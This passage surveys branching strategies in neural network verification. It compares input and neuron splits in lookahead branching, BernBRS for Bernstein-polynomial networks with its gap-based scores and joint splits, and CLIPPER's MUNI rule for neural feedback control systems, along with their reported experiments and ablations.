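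Looking two steps ahead avoids this mistake, because two ReLU splits lower the bound to 2, while halving x1 twice lowers it only to 2.4. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea for neurons. FSB, a rule that β-CROWN can use, makes a shortlist with BaBSR's score and tries one split on each candidate. Davis and colleagues try two levels of splits, but only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice does the most damage.

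In Marabou, lookahead scores each trial split by a·b/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of ReLUs fixed in the two halves. Fixing five on each side scores 2.3, while fixing nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. Lookahead made both Marabou and α,β-CROWN faster and helped them solve up to 57 per cent more instances. The candidates were all neurons, though trial splits would work just as well for evaluating input splits.

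A verifier can also avoid the comparison by making both kinds of split together. Kaulen and colleagues report that CORA does this. Splitting one input and one neuron together produces up to four subproblems instead of two.

### BernBRS: dividing up the gap

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, compute preimages, which they call backward reachable sets, for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. On a range [l, u], such a function has the form

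σ(z) = Σ_i c_i · C(n, i) · (z − l)^i · (u − z)^(n−i) / (u − l)^n,

where n is the degree, i runs from 0 to n and C(n, i) is the binomial coefficient. Training sets the coefficients c_i separately for each neuron. The curve always stays between the smallest and the largest coefficient, and the coefficients for a narrower range follow from the old ones by a short calculation. This makes it quick to bound a neuron again after a split.

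A subproblem in BernBRS consists of an input box and an interval for every neuron's pre-activation. BernBRS first bounds the output, then works backwards from the target to shrink the intervals. For example, if the output is a + b, with a and b both in [0, 1], and the target is an output of at most 0.5, then neither a nor b can exceed 0.5. What remains gives both an under-approximation (the inner set) and an over-approximation (the outer set), which PREMAP needs separate runs to compute.

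BernBRS encloses each activation between two parallel lines. The lower and upper bounds on the output therefore have the same coefficients and differ only by a constant, the gap. This gap is exactly

Σ_j θ_j, with θ_j = |λ_j| · g_j,

where g_j is the vertical distance between neuron j's two lines and λ_j is the coefficient of that neuron's output in the bound. Each θ_j is the part of the gap that neuron j causes. If the target has several conditions, BernBRS uses the gap of one that is still undecided.

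The distance g_j shrinks roughly with the square of the neuron's range, so halving the range removes about three quarters of θ_j. The neuron's score is therefore ¾·θ_j. Halving an input narrows many neurons by a little. If S_ij is the share of neuron j's range that comes from input i, the range shrinks by a factor of about 1 − S_ij/2, and the input's score is

Σ_j θ_j · (1 − (1 − S_ij/2)²).

The input and neuron scores both estimate how much a split would reduce the gap. Suppose neuron A causes 0.6 of a gap of 1, neuron B causes 0.4, and input x1 accounts for three quarters of A's range and half of B's. Splitting A scores 0.45 and halving x1 scores 0.54, so BernBRS halves x1. If A caused 0.9 of the gap and B caused 0.1, splitting A would score 0.68 and halving x1 would score 0.59, so BernBRS would split A.

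When there are many inputs, each input's shares are small, so neurons tend to score higher than inputs. The choice between them doesn't require a threshold for the number of inputs, and it also depends on the number of neurons. For example, if 784 inputs contribute equally to every neuron and all neurons cause equal parts of the gap, an input scores higher than a neuron once there are about 590 neurons.

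The scale still favours inputs in one respect. An input's score includes the error it removes throughout the network, but a neuron's score includes only that neuron's own error, although narrowing an early neuron also narrows later ones. If a first-layer neuron depends only on x1 and has the same midpoint, halving its range makes the same cut as halving the range of x1, yet x1 gets the higher score if it affects any other neuron that contributes to the gap. DeepSplit avoids this by including a neuron's effect on later neurons.

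### Splitting many neurons with few children

When BernBRS chooses an input, it cuts the box in half. When it chooses a neuron, it usually splits several neurons together, because halving one neuron's range can be inefficient when there are many inputs. A first-layer pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it nears its limits only when nearly all the inputs are extreme at once. For 784 inputs with typical random weights, it stays within about the middle tenth of its range over more than 99.99 per cent of the box. Restricting the neuron to that part reduces its relaxation error to roughly a hundredth of its original value, whereas bisection reduces it to a quarter.

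BernBRS finds this middle part by running the network on random points from the box. For each neuron, it takes the central interval to be everything within four standard deviations of the mean pre-activation. It then goes through the neurons from the highest score down until it has covered 80 per cent of the total score, and keeps those whose central interval is less than half as wide as their range.

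Cutting p neurons into a low part, a central part and a high part in every combination would produce 3^p children. BernBRS cuts the next neuron only where all the earlier ones are in their central intervals. With two neurons, A and B, there are five children:

- A is low
- A is high
- A is central and B is low
- A is central and B is high
- both are central

Each further neuron replaces the last child with three, a net gain of two, so p neurons give at most 2p + 1 children. Ten neurons give at most 21 children instead of 59,049. There are fewer children because B is left uncut where A is low or high. The bounds there stay looser, but those parts should contain very few inputs. This suits a tool designed to cover as much volume as possible. A yes-or-no verifier would benefit less, because it has to prove the property on every part, however small.

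Soundness doesn't depend on the samples, because the children cover the whole subproblem for any choice of central intervals. If an input puts all p neurons inside their central intervals, it belongs to the last child. Otherwise, it belongs to one of the two outer children of the first neuron that falls outside its interval. An unlucky sample can waste computation by putting a cut in a bad place, but no inputs are lost. BernBRS also uses estimated volumes to decide which subproblem to process next, and a wrong estimate changes only the order. Any region still undecided when the budget runs out stays in the outer set.

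BernBRS also defines the children by the network's real pre-activations, even in deep layers, so it avoids the error that PREMAP can make when it replaces a bent boundary with a flat plane. But this means that some of its pieces are not polytopes, and checking whether an input is in one of those pieces requires running the network.

A weakness of the score is that BernBRS compares the best input with the best single neuron, but may then split many neurons at once. The comparison ignores both the extra gain from splitting them together and the extra children this creates.

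### What BernBRS was compared with

Albool and Shoukry first ran BernBRS 859 times on random networks with two inputs, where a fine grid shows the true preimage. No grid point contradicted the inner or outer sets. On image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs, they then compared BernBRS with a baseline that splits only inputs and uses CROWN-style linear bounds (β-CROWN extends CROWN). They could not use PREMAP because it handles only ReLU networks.

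The table shows some of the averages over three images. Both tools had similar running times. The inner ratio is the share of the true preimage that the inner set covers. The outer ratio is the preimage's volume divided by that of the outer set. Both ratios are 1 for an exact answer. Because the preimage fills about half of the box, an outer ratio of 0.5 means the outer set covers almost the whole box.

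| Network | Change per input | BernBRS, inner | BernBRS, outer | Baseline, inner | Baseline, outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 0.02 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 100 | 8/255 | 0.649 | 0.741 | 0 | 0.504 |
| Traffic signs, 4 layers of 500 | 8/255 | 0.372 | 0.642 | 0 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 500, different training | 8/255 | 0.018 | 0.508 | 0 | 0.497 |

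The baseline's inner set was empty in all 108 runs, although it made a median of 4,095 splits, compared with about 400 for BernBRS. The baseline is a weak comparison for testing whether mixing input and neuron splits helps. Even 8,191 splits of a box amount to only 13 rounds of halving, spread over hundreds or thousands of inputs. Unlike the baseline, BernBRS also works backwards from the target, and it splits the first layer's neurons jointly before it scores anything.

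BernBRS used joint splits on these networks. On the traffic-sign network in the table, it produced about 4,400 subproblems from 400 splits. The first-layer split accounts for at most 1,001 of these, and 400 two-way splits would add at most 800, so many splits must have produced more than two subproblems. These figures don't show how many splits, if any, were on inputs.

The opposite happened on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Albool and Shoukry approximated the robot's motion by linear steps and merged up to 20 of them with its controller into one network. They computed which states lead to a fall. Input splits made up 99.6 per cent of all splits, and joint splits occurred in only 19 of 200 runs. This fits the geometry, since a first-layer neuron's central interval can be narrow enough only with more than 21 inputs, and HalfCheetah's state has 17 numbers.

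BernBRS still beat the baseline here. Albool and Shoukry let the baseline run longer than BernBRS on 185 boxes, and it overtook BernBRS on none of them. Both tools split inputs almost exclusively, so most of this advantage must come from better bounds, the backward step or a better choice of input.

BernBRS also analysed a Bernstein copy of the last part of TinyBERT, a small language model used here to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The inputs were the 312 numbers that represent one word. BernBRS proved that 6,320 of 6,321 substitute words left the copy's label unchanged. None of the experiments includes a version of BernBRS that uses only one kind of split, so the mixed rule's contribution is unknown.

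### CLIPPER: a third place to split

Akinwande and colleagues developed CLIPPER for neural feedback systems, in which a network repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and chooses a control action. In each step of length δ, the state changes from x_t to

x_(t+1) = x_t + (F(x_t) + B·u(x_t) + ε_t)·δ,

where F describes the system's own motion, u is the network, B determines which parts of the state it controls, and ε_t is a disturbance. The property is that the system reaches a goal, avoids unsafe states, or both. CLIPPER joins all the time steps into one large graph and passes linear bounds through it. The relaxation error comes from the nonlinear motion as well as from the network's neurons.

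CLIPPER can halve the range of an initial state variable, which is an ordinary input split, or the range of a neuron's pre-activation. It can also halve the range of a state variable at a later time. For example, if a car's speed after ten steps lies between 10 and 20 metres per second, one subproblem can cover the trajectories with speeds below 15 at that step and the other those with speeds above 15. The boundary this split creates among the initial states can be curved, as with a split on a deep neuron. But the split tightens the bounds on everything computed from that speed afterwards, much as an input split does. Akinwande and colleagues call any split of a state variable, initial or later, enclosure refinement.

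Existing rules for choosing what to split include BaBSB for inputs, BaBSR and FSB for ReLUs, and GenBaB's BBPS for other functions. CLIPPER uses its own rule, MUNI, instead of switching between these. MUNI computes the gradient of the bound with respect to each quantity it could split, then picks the quantity whose gradient has the largest absolute value.

This puts every candidate on the same scale, but the scale is crude. A gradient measures the effect of a change of one unit, so expressing a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes its score a thousand times smaller, even though the split is the same. Multiplying the gradient by the width of the range, as ReluVal does, would remove this dependence on units. Kern and colleagues' objection also applies, because a quantity can strongly influence the bound without causing any of its error. Akinwande and colleagues leave better rules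 to future work.

On twelve problems from a 2025 competition for such systems, CLIPPER produced results for ten. It proved six of the eight true properties and computed the reachable states for the four false ones. CORA, the next best tool, produced results for eight. But MUNI never chose a neuron split on these problems. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the error came from the motion rather than the controllers. On a problem that involves steering a simple car, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass.

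The ablation compares CLIPPER restricted to splitting the initial state with CLIPPER allowed to split the state at any time, using 96 subproblems for each. A smaller final volume means a tighter result.

| Problem | Initial state only, time | Initial state only, volume | State at any time, time | State at any time, volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 86.1 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 107.9 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
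| Attitude control | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Splitting later states reduced the volume by 27 and 40 per cent, but took 25 and 15 per cent longer. The advantage would probably be smaller if the comparison fixed the running time instead of the number of subproblems.

MUNI again chose no neuron splits on a larger, image-based controller for emergency braking, where they were more likely to help. An earlier study had left 3,868 regions of the controller's state space undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them, nearly all by a simple argument about braking distance that needs no analysis of the network. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 regions to need neuron splits.

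### Testing the mixture itself

An experiment could isolate the benefit of mixing by keeping the bounding method fixed and running the verifier three times, once with both kinds of split, once with only input splits and once with only neuron splits. It could use BernBRS on networks where its rule alternates between the two. On CLIPPER's current problems, removing neuron splits would change nothing, because MUNI never selects them.

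*FocusBranch* (2026) reports an ablation of this form for a different pair of splits, in a verifier for robustness when only a limited number of pixels can change. The first split works on subproblems that each cover many possible perturbations, and the second refines individual difficult subproblems. With up to five changed pixels, the full verifier solved 61 of 70 instances, compared with 49 without the first split and 56 without the second.

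Mixing clearly helped there, but the setting was favourable. It was chosen because the verifier's starting points were fairly evenly balanced between the two kinds. Removing the first kind also removed the planning step that picks a starting point, which may explain part of the drop to 49.
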